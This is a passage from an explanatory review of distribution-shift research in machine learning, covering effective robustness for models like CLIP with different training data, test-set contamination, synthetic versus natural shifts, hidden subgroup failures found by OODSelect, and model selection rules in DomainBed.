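Effective robustness is a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy relative to that of ordinary models with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy. It is straightforward to calculate when all the models were trained on the same dataset. But if one was trained on ImageNet and another on captioned web images, no single test set is in-distribution for both, and which model looks more robust can depend on the choice of test set.

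In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned images. The YFCC models were versions of CLIP, which classifies a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. CLIP therefore needs no labelled examples from ImageNet (zero-shot classification).

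Shi and colleagues used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. When they plotted accuracy on it against ImageNet accuracy, the line for models trained on YFCC was above the line for models trained on ImageNet, except at very low accuracies, so the YFCC models looked more robust. When they replaced ImageNet with a test set drawn from YFCC as the reference, the line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher. The models and their accuracies on ImageNetV2 were the same in both plots.

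The reversal happens because models tend to do worse on a reference test set from a source they didn't train on. The baseline then predicts a low OOD accuracy for them, which they easily exceed. Here is an invented example with two sources, P and Q:

| | Test set from P | Test set from Q | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on P | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Model trained on Q | 70% | 80% | 65% |

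Suppose that the model trained on P lies on the same line as ordinary models trained on P, and that this line has a slope of 1 on logit axes. The model trained on Q has 70% accuracy on P's test set, for which the line predicts 52% on the shifted data, and its effective robustness is 13 points. If we instead use Q's test set and a line through the model trained on Q, the model trained on P has an effective robustness of 13 points.

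### A reference test set for each source

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once. They proceed as follows:

1. Hold out a labelled test set from each training source. Web collections have captions rather than class labels, so they matched the text accompanying each image to ImageNet's class names and kept images that matched exactly one class. For YFCC, this gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes.
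2. Train many baseline models on each source, on fractions of it, and on mixtures of the two sources, to get varied combinations of the two ID accuracies.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on both ID test sets and on the shifted one, using only the classes that all three share.
4. Fit a plane to the results on logit axes, by least squares.
5. Subtract the plane's prediction from each model's actual OOD accuracy.

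If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, the plane is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b,$$

and the effective robustness of model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f), \mathrm{acc}_2(f)\big).$$

This is the model's vertical distance from the plane, converted to percentage points. In the invented example, a plane with $w_x = w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$ predicts 65% for both models, so the two are equally robust.

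The table gives Shi and colleagues' average effective robustness, in points, with one reference test set and with two. They fitted a separate baseline for each comparison. They sampled 15 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The last four rows are averages over ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes.

| Comparison | Training data | One reference | Two references |
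|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10 | −1.65 | −0.76 |
| | ImageNet | +3.91 | +0.56 |
| ImageNet and YFCC, on four test sets | ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| | YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION, on four test sets | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10.2, the second reference also reduced the average error in predicting a model's accuracy from 2.22 points to 0.95. The results for CLIP are more surprising, because researchers had thought it was exceptionally robust. With ImageNet as the only reference, the CLIP models trained on LAION were 11 points more robust than the ImageNet models, but this difference disappeared with two references.

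A plane always fits the models used to construct it at least as well as a line does, but one extra coefficient can hardly explain the change on ImageNet-R, where R-squared across 107 models rose from 0.22 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues also tested models left out of the fit. For downloaded CLIP models trained on 400 million LAION images, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 of the original 39.8 points remained on ImageNet-R.

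Shi and colleagues averaged the weights of CLIP models before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and the averaged models also kept some of the gains. Those pretrained on LAION kept an average of 4.7 points, and 10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because it is unclear what an averaged model's training distribution is.

### Limits of the remedy

The method requires knowing what every model trained on, and it assumes that the training sources are closer to one another than to the shifted data. It also requires many models. Each comparison in the table used between 103 and 148 models and covered only two sources. The formula extends to more sources by adding a term for each, but fitting it well would take more models, and Shi and colleagues leave this for future work.

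The paper doesn't recommend replacing the single-reference measure when all the models share a training set. Among the 14 LAION models, the two measures ranked most pairs in opposite orders for effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (Kendall's τ of −0.49). The plane fitted that test set almost perfectly, so the differences being ranked were small and may have been mostly noise.

A second reference can also hide an ability that users care about. LAION contains drawings as well as photographs, so some models may owe part of their accuracy on the LAION test set to their skill with drawings. The baseline then already includes this skill, and it no longer counts as robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. That is reasonable if a researcher wants to know whether CLIP responds unusually well to unfamiliar data, but a user with drawings to classify needs the accuracies themselves. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues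 (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, report them for two such models:

| Test set | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | CLIP trained on LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2% | 62.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 65.6% | 55.1% |
| ObjectNet | 36.6% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.6% | 49.4% |

CLIP is the better choice for drawings, whatever its effective robustness, unless it scored well only because it had already seen the test images.

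### Did CLIP train on the test data?

Before Shi and colleagues' work, researchers had traced CLIP's robustness to its training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out training set size as the cause, because changing only the size does not move models off their accuracy trend line. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that changing the pretraining data could improve effective robustness. Both used ImageNet as the reference. Shi and colleagues agree that the data matter, but attribute the apparent gain to a reference that doesn't match the training data. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, cite Shi and colleagues' result as evidence that the reference distribution affects accuracy trends.

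The training data may also have contained the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION and found near-duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%), whereas ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates of 18. LAION had near-duplicates of 1% of the images in ImageNet-R and none of those in ObjectNet. Even if CLIP had classified every duplicated sketch correctly, its accuracy on the remaining sketches would be 47.8%, so duplicates can account for very little of its lead.

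In a stricter test, they removed every LAION image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did, about 8.3 million images, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still well above the roughly 14% predicted by the trend for ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP. But the training data still contained many less similar drawings, and training on drawings of cats may help a model recognize drawings of dogs.

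Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) therefore tried to remove drawings altogether. They trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and estimated that renditions made up at least 7.9% of a de-duplicated version of LAION. The share was still at least 6.4% in the training set from which the earlier study had removed close matches to six test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on photographs and renditions, after removing images of the wrong kind from each test set.

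| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions such as drawings, its accuracy on them fell by more than half. Its effective robustness on renditions, relative to ImageNet models, also fell sharply. On shifted photographs, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, its effective robustness matched that of ordinary CLIP models. Training on renditions therefore explains much of CLIP's success on them, but not its results on shifted photographs.

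These findings weaken the claim that CLIP handles unfamiliar styles well. They matter less to a user whose drawings resemble those on the web, since CLIP's training on web drawings will help there too. Duplicates of test images in the training data are still a concern for this user, because a model can memorize the answer to a test image without getting better at classifying the user's images.

Varied training data help somewhat with a style the model has never seen. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of data and tested it on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, 30.1% when the mixture included paintings, clip art and other styles but not sketches, and 44.3% when it also included sketches of the test classes. CLIP also had higher effective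 robustness than conventional classifiers in the same setup, which suggests that the choice of images may not explain its whole advantage.

### When the training data are unknown

OpenAI did not release the training data for its original CLIP models. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's own analysis of overlap with test sets. They also can't build a matching in-distribution (ID) test set for plotting ID accuracy against accuracy on shifted data. They can still compare models' accuracies on the shifted data directly. They can also calculate effective robustness against several public reference sets, but if the answer depends on the reference set, there is no basis for concluding which model is more robust.

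Even these comparisons reveal little about performance on unfamiliar data if the test set is too easy for web-trained models. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that this is true of the common benchmarks for domain generalization, in which models train on some styles or settings and are tested on another. CLIP already scores highly on these benchmarks without further training. Son and colleagues instead fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, ranked by how much their images and class names differed from ImageNet's. Performance tended to be worse on the more distant datasets (correlation −0.76). The image part of the distance score alone had a correlation of only −0.10, so a user can't expect to predict failures just from how unusual the images look.

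Training a model to forget certain image styles gives a rough substitute for a model that never saw them. In one experiment, CLIP was trained to forget the styles in DomainNet, a dataset that includes sketches, paintings and clip art, until it could no longer distinguish those images from random noise internally. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell only from 57.9% to 45.5%, while average accuracy on the 33 other datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Still, fine-tuning the altered model revealed a large difference between methods. MIRO, which keeps a model's features close to the pretrained ones, reached 74.1% on ImageNet, compared with 69.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but only 33.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 52.6%.

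Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, describe a check that needs the pretrained model but not its training data. Before fine-tuning, they score how closely the model matches each test image to a caption with the correct label. They discard images with extreme scores, which often had wrong labels or contained the answer as text, and report accuracy separately for well-matched and poorly matched images. The match score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than whether LAION contained a similar image.

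On five standard datasets, a leading fine-tuning method called CLIPood averaged 84.7% on well-matched images and 57.1% on poorly matched ones, which pretraining had covered badly. A model that had also trained on the test domain scored 91.0% and 75.8%, so the poorly matched images are harder even without a shift. CLIPood led a combination of two older methods by 0.4 points on the full test sets, but not on the poorly matched images, where the older methods scored 57.2%. The split depends on the pretrained model, so it is fair only for comparing methods that start from the same one.

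Public training data allow a more direct check. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests only combinations of concepts that occur in real benchmarks but never in the pretraining data. Another option is to invent new test conditions, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) did in *LAION-C*. They designed six image distortions to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models, because web images already contain the blur and compression used in older tests. But these distortions are synthetic, so good results on them are weak evidence of how a model will perform with new cameras or in new hospitals.

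Researchers can use statistical tests to look for signs that a model has memorized a benchmark, for example by checking whether it assigns the examples a higher probability in their published order than in other orders. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applied such a test to 12 pairs of models and benchmarks and obtained two significant results. The study attributes one apparent signal, on a pathology benchmark, to the way the benchmark's makers had grouped questions by slide. A test for memorized examples also can't show whether a model has trained on other images of the same kind.

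Differences in training data can also make one model more robust to some shifts and another more robust to others. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to variation in shape, while those trained on OpenAI's data were more robust to variation in background and pose.

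## Is one shifted test set enough?

A good result on one shifted test set is weak evidence that a model will do well under other shifts. It can also hide failures within that test set, because a large gain on some examples can outweigh small losses on many others.

### From synthetic shifts to natural ones

Synthetic tests would be a convenient substitute for natural ones if the same models were robust to both. Taori and colleagues checked this with the ImageNet models that had extra training data or special training for robustness. They correlated each model's effective robustness on four natural test sets (how far its OOD accuracy was above or below the baseline) with its robustness to two kinds of synthetic change.

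| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to image corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Even the strongest of these correlations leaves 63% of the variation unexplained. Some corruptions, such as brightness and blur, predicted robustness on these test sets better than others. But training a network on brightened or blurred images did not make it much more robust on the test sets.

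Robustness to one corruption did not reliably carry over to others, either. ResNet-50 networks trained on one corruption were mostly robust to that one alone, and adversarially trained networks became less robust to changes in contrast. Robustness to one natural shift can also fail to carry over to another. Training a ResNet-50 with two methods of altering images, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave it 11.2 points of effective robustness on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R, but no consistent gain across the four test sets in the table.

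Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. Across models, the average score over 15 synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night. They concluded that developers do not need to collect such photographs. Correlations for single conditions were less consistent, at 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between synthetic brightness and real night scenes. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog (0.68) better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it predicts.

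The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, while Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of ID accuracy. Suppose that synthetic and real-weather scores each have a correlation of 0.87 with the ordinary test score and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would then be 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76. A developer could use the synthetic score to find models that do better in real weather, but the ordinary score would be a better guide. Because Agnihotri and colleagues did not adjust for ID accuracy, it remains unclear whether the synthetic tests add anything to the ordinary one.

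### Predictors that fail on the next shift

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) found that no single property of a model, among those they compared, was the best predictor of its accuracy on all the shifts. The candidates included ID accuracy and various measures of how smoothly a model's predictions change as an image changes.

One of their measures treats an image as a sum of waves. The positions of the waves, called phases, carry most of the information about edges and shapes. They moved the phases of one image toward those of another in small steps and measured how much the model's predictions fluctuated along the way. The table gives the R-squared for predicting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy and from this phase measure, with separate results for versions of CLIP and other ImageNet models.

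| Test set | CLIP models, ID accuracy | CLIP models, phase measure | Other models, ID accuracy | Other models, phase measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| ObjectNet | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Testing only on ImageNetV2 would suggest that ID accuracy is enough to predict OOD accuracy, which isn't true for CLIP models on the other four test sets. The phase measure looks like a good replacement for ID accuracy for CLIP models, but its relationship with OOD accuracy reverses across model groups, with smoother predictions going with higher OOD accuracy among CLIP models and lower OOD accuracy among the others. The 33 CLIP models were also blends of the original and fine-tuned versions of only three networks, which makes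 a close fit easier to get.

Even ID accuracy can correlate positively with accuracy on one shift and negatively with accuracy on another. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues removed between 50% and 95% of the weights from several CIFAR-10 networks. With one removal method, the networks with higher ID accuracy did better on images with altered brightness (R-squared 0.97) but tended to do worse on images with random noise (R-squared 0.47). A developer who tested only one corruption could easily pick the wrong network for the other.

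### Partial correlations between test sets

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in language models. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned OPT models (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 models (7 to 32 billion) on a few examples from either the SNLI or the MNLI dataset. At several checkpoints during fine-tuning, they measured accuracy on the ID test set and seven others.

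A model that is getting better at the task will usually improve on all the test sets together, so raw correlations between OOD scores are likely to be high. Boglioni and colleagues therefore calculate partial correlations, which remove the effect of ID performance:

1. For each OOD test set $d$, fit a curve $f^d$ that predicts the OOD score from the ID score across checkpoints.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score at each checkpoint $t$ to get a residual, $e^d_t = s^d_t - f^d(s^{\mathrm{ID}}_t)$.
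3. Correlate the residuals for one test set with those for another.

A positive partial correlation means that when a checkpoint does better than expected on one test set, it tends to do better than expected on the other too. This invented example shows how much the adjustment can matter:

| Checkpoint | ID score | Score on A | Score on B | Residual on A | Residual on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
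| 1 | 60 | 52 | 38 | +2 | −2 |
| 2 | 70 | 58 | 52 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | 80 | 68 | 62 | −2 | +2 |
| 4 | 90 | 82 | 68 | +2 | −2 |

The best-fitting lines predict a score 10 points below the ID score on A and 20 points below it on B. The residuals from these lines have a correlation of −1, so any checkpoint that scores higher than predicted on A scores lower than predicted on B. The raw scores on A and B still have a correlation of 0.94, so the two tests look almost interchangeable when only raw scores are compared.

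Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the real partial correlations. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made no consistent difference.

The accuracies themselves show what this can mean for a choice between two models. These are averages over three runs for the largest model in each family, after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI:

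| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail, which comes from science exams, but 22 points lower on WNLI, where the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. A developer who tested on only one of these sets would choose a different model depending on which set it was. This disagreement does not depend on the adversarial sets (HANS, ANLI and PAWS), whose makers designed them to expose known weaknesses.

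The partial correlations are weaker evidence about choosing between finished models, because they compare checkpoints of the same model. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to be similar, so a few runs contain fewer independent observations than they appear to, and large correlations can arise by chance. The OPT models scored close to 50% on several test sets, which is no better than guessing, and residuals at that level are mostly noise. The study covers only one task, models of at most 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on no more than 128 examples. More thorough training might give steadier results.

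### Failures hidden within one test set

Testing on more shifts does not help if averaging hides a problem in each result. Suppose one model has higher ID accuracy than another. On shifted data, it is 10 points better on 23% of the images and one point worse on the other 77%. Its overall OOD accuracy is then about 1.5 points higher, which looks like an ordinary case of accuracy on the line, even though the model does worse on most of the images.

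*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, presents a method called OODSelect that searches for such cases. It looks for a subset of a given size $S$ on which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data and measure the ID accuracy of each.
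2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Give every OOD example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. These weights determine each model's accuracy on the selected examples.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and selected OOD accuracy as negative as possible, while keeping the sum of the weights close to $S$.

With both accuracies on the probit scale, the quantity to minimize is

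$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}^{\,s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for selecting too many or too few examples.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. For the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 images from a new location, but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000.

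The paper's detailed results give a weaker correlation of −0.46 for the same X-ray subset. The next table uses those results to list the largest subset of each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The last column uses only the models' order, which is what matters for choosing between them.

| OOD data | Size of subset | Correlation, all data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
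|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 (Camelyon17) | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Object photographs (VLCS) | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 (Camelyon17) | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
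| Sketches (PACS) | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The comments are the clearest case, since models with higher ID accuracy generally ranked lower on nearly half of them. The X-ray result is also much firmer for a slightly smaller subset of 50,000, where both correlations are below −0.8. On the hospital 5 and sketch subsets, however, the model ranking still agrees somewhat with the ID ranking, so a minority of models with extreme scores may be producing the negative correlation. The much-cited 1,000 camera-trap images have a rank correlation of only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18.

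### Does the search create the negative trend?

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for examples that produced a negative correlation. They selected examples using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%. The negative trends therefore don't come from fitting the chance errors of individual models. A random split can still put closely related models, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, in both the selection and evaluation sets. When the researchers kept each architecture family in a single set, the correlations became weaker, but they report that their conclusions held.

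They also compared the selected subsets with random ones of the same size. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full set, so using fewer images does not by itself reverse the trend. Among the sketches, the search found only 250 images that met the threshold, and at 750 images the correlation had disappeared. If the procedure could produce a negative trend from any data, it should have found a larger subset of sketches.

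A third comparison used the images that the most models got wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report correlations near zero for these, and conclude that OODSelect does more than pick out difficult or wrongly labelled examples. This evidence is less convincing, because if nearly every model gets an image wrong, accuracy on such images hardly varies between models, and we should expect a correlation near zero. The correlation was clearly negative in some larger sets of difficult images, reaching −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays. Wrong labels could contribute to this, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong.

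The size of a subset also exaggerates the size of the problem. Suppose that all the models are right on 40,000 of the 55,000 selected X-rays and wrong on another 5,000. Those images add the same amount to every model's accuracy, so the trend could come entirely from the other 10,000. The result does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of X-rays. The correlation also doesn't measure how many points lower the better models score.

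Knowing what the selected images have in common would help. The selected camera-trap photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rejected ones look more like the training data, with the animal centred in daylight. In the X-ray data, 68% of patients in the selected subset had a condition labelled "Pleural Other", compared with 61% overall. That difference is statistically significant, but too small to help a hospital identify which patients to worry about. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tried to describe the subsets automatically with language and vision models, without consistent success.

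A subset that exposes a weakness in one population of models may not do so in another. For vision-language models not trained on the ID data, accuracy on the selected examples rose with ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The ID images and the selected examples may have been equally unfamiliar to these models, or equally familiar from their training data.

These checks show that the search alone does not explain everything, and the evidence from the comments and X-rays is strong. Teney and colleagues had found inverse trends across whole test sets, the form of misspecification that a developer can see in an ordinary plot. OODSelect adds evidence that the trend can be negative in a sizeable part of the data even when the overall trend is positive.

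### How many shifts to report, and which ones

None of these studies establishes a sufficient number of shifts, but a simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a developer tests a model on $k$ shifts and that the next shift it meets comes from the same pool, chosen at random. Any of the $k+1$ shifts is then equally likely to be the one on which the model does worst, so the chance that the new one is worse than everything tested is

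$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If shifts were sampled at random, the chance that a model would do worse on the next shift than on any tested so far would be 50% after one test, 25% after three and 12.5% after seven. Real shifts are not a random sample, since researchers often build benchmarks from data that are easy to obtain or that existing models find hard. A few tests that resemble the expected changes are therefore more useful than many that do not. For a wildlife classifier, these might be new locations, a later season and a different make of camera. Fifteen synthetic corruptions are a poor replacement for these tests, but a corruption test is useful when the corruption is likely, for example if the lenses often get wet.

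The strength of a shift matters too. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on each kind of shift at increasing strengths. As images became more cartoon-like, the gaps between models grew, and most failures occurred around one particular strength, whereas with snow, failures accumulated gradually. A test at a single mild setting could make two models look equally good even if one would fail much sooner as the shift got stronger.

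Developers can look for hidden failures within each shift by reporting accuracy and the number of examples for each group they already know about, such as day and night photographs. Few could run OODSelect themselves, as it took up to 4,200 trained models per dataset, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have released their subsets. Some recent benchmarks still reduce their results to very few numbers. *ControlledShifts* (2026), for example, tests trajectory prediction models under several shifts and averages the results into one score for each aspect of robustness. Such a score helps rank models, but users also need the result for the shift they expect.

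## How can a model be chosen when the data it will meet are not available?

A developer whose training data come from several hospitals or camera locations can choose between models by testing them on held-out examples from those sources. The usual form of this, in-distribution (ID) validation, sometimes leads to choosing a model that relies on a misleading cue, so researchers have looked for better selection rules. They have also tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, which are often much easier to get than labelled data.

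No rule can pick the better model for every possible future dataset. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. Suppose two checkpoints give different answers for some input. The future data could consist entirely of that input, with either checkpoint's answer as the correct label. The developer has the same information in both cases, so no rule can guarantee picking the better checkpoint in both. Real data are less arbitrary than this, and a rule can help if the new data are related to the training data in the way the rule assumes.

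### Three selection rules

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three rules for choosing a model and introduces DomainBed, a software testbed for them. Each DomainBed dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers hold out one domain for testing and train on the others.

- Training-domain validation: split every training domain, train on 80% of each, and pool the remaining 20% into one validation set. Choose the model with the highest accuracy on that set. This assumes that the new data will resemble the training data.
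- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: for each hyperparameter setting, train one model per training domain, leaving that domain out, and measure its accuracy there. Choose the setting with the best average, then train a final model on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains come from one wider population, as if someone had picked hospitals at random from a list.
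- Oracle selection: choose the model with the highest accuracy on labelled validation examples from the test domain. This needs no assumption about the shift, but it uses labels that a real developer would not have.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each training method 20 oracle queries (evaluations on the test domain) per search, one for each hyperparameter setting, and considered only the final checkpoint of each run. Without a limit on queries, a researcher could train on the test domain. They also argue that a training method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters, because that choice requires assumptions about the new data, just as training does.

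### How much the rule matters

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared plain training with eight domain generalization methods on seven image datasets. Plain training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes error over all the training examples and ignores which domain they came from. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains, averaged over the datasets.

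| Selection rule | Plain training | Best specialised method | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.9% |

No specialised method beat plain training by more than one point under any of the rules. With training-domain validation, plain training also beat the best published averages on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that the same changes might improve the older methods.

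Changing the selection rule changed plain training's average accuracy by up to five points, far more than changing the training method did. Most of that difference comes from one synthetic dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label differs between domains. Plain training scored 52.0% there with training-domain validation, 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out and 58.5% with the oracle. On the other six datasets its averages were 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%, so the two usable rules differed by less than a point.

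Leaving out a domain imitates deployment, but there are two likely reasons it didn't work better. The first is that the validation models have one domain fewer to learn from than the final model, so the best settings may differ. The second is that most of these datasets have only four domains. With one hidden for testing, the developer has only three results to average, and the shifts among the three remaining domains may not resemble the shift to the hidden one.

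At least one later method, SWAD, improves on plain training. It averages a network's weights over a stretch of training instead of picking one checkpoint. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared methods on five datasets, and SWAD averaged 72.9% while plain training averaged 69.6%. SWAD still led by two to three points when they changed the pretraining and, on the two largest datasets, tested each model on two domains.

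### Oracle results and hidden leaks

The DomainBed results on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs show that an oracle result can mislead. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every domain.

| Selection rule | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Oracle | 52.7% | 50.9% |

Comparing IRM's oracle result with an ordinary result for plain training would show a gain of 3.7 points for IRM. When the oracle rule is used for both, IRM is 1.8 points worse than plain training. The apparent gain comes from the selection rule, so a developer without labels from the new location would not get it.

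Oracle results are still useful as a reference, since they show whether better models were available. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares two checkpoints from the same run, the one with the best accuracy on the training domains and the best one for the target domain. In the study's most complex configurations, validation on the training domains recovered only about 53% of the available gain in one test setting and 26% in the other. One network was 1.0 point worse than plain training at the checkpoint that validation picked, and 2.8 points better at its best checkpoint. These figures probably overstate the loss somewhat, because the highest of many noisy test scores is partly due to luck. Oracle results can also be too low if the oracle has few queries. For plain training on Office-Home, a dataset of household objects in four styles, DomainBed's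 oracle did 0.4 points worse than ordinary validation.

Test data can influence the choice even in a study that uses training-domain validation, because researchers may narrow the range of hyperparameter values they search after seeing test results. Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on several new domains, since a setting that happens to suit one is less likely to suit them all. They checked this on DomainNet and on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different surroundings. They trained on three of each dataset's six domains and let an oracle choose a single setting for one, two or all three of the others. The table shows the oracle's advantage over training-domain validation, in points.

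| Test domains | Choosing for one | Choosing for two | Choosing for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Three test domains reduced the leak by between 35% and 79%, but never removed it.

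### Practice in 2026

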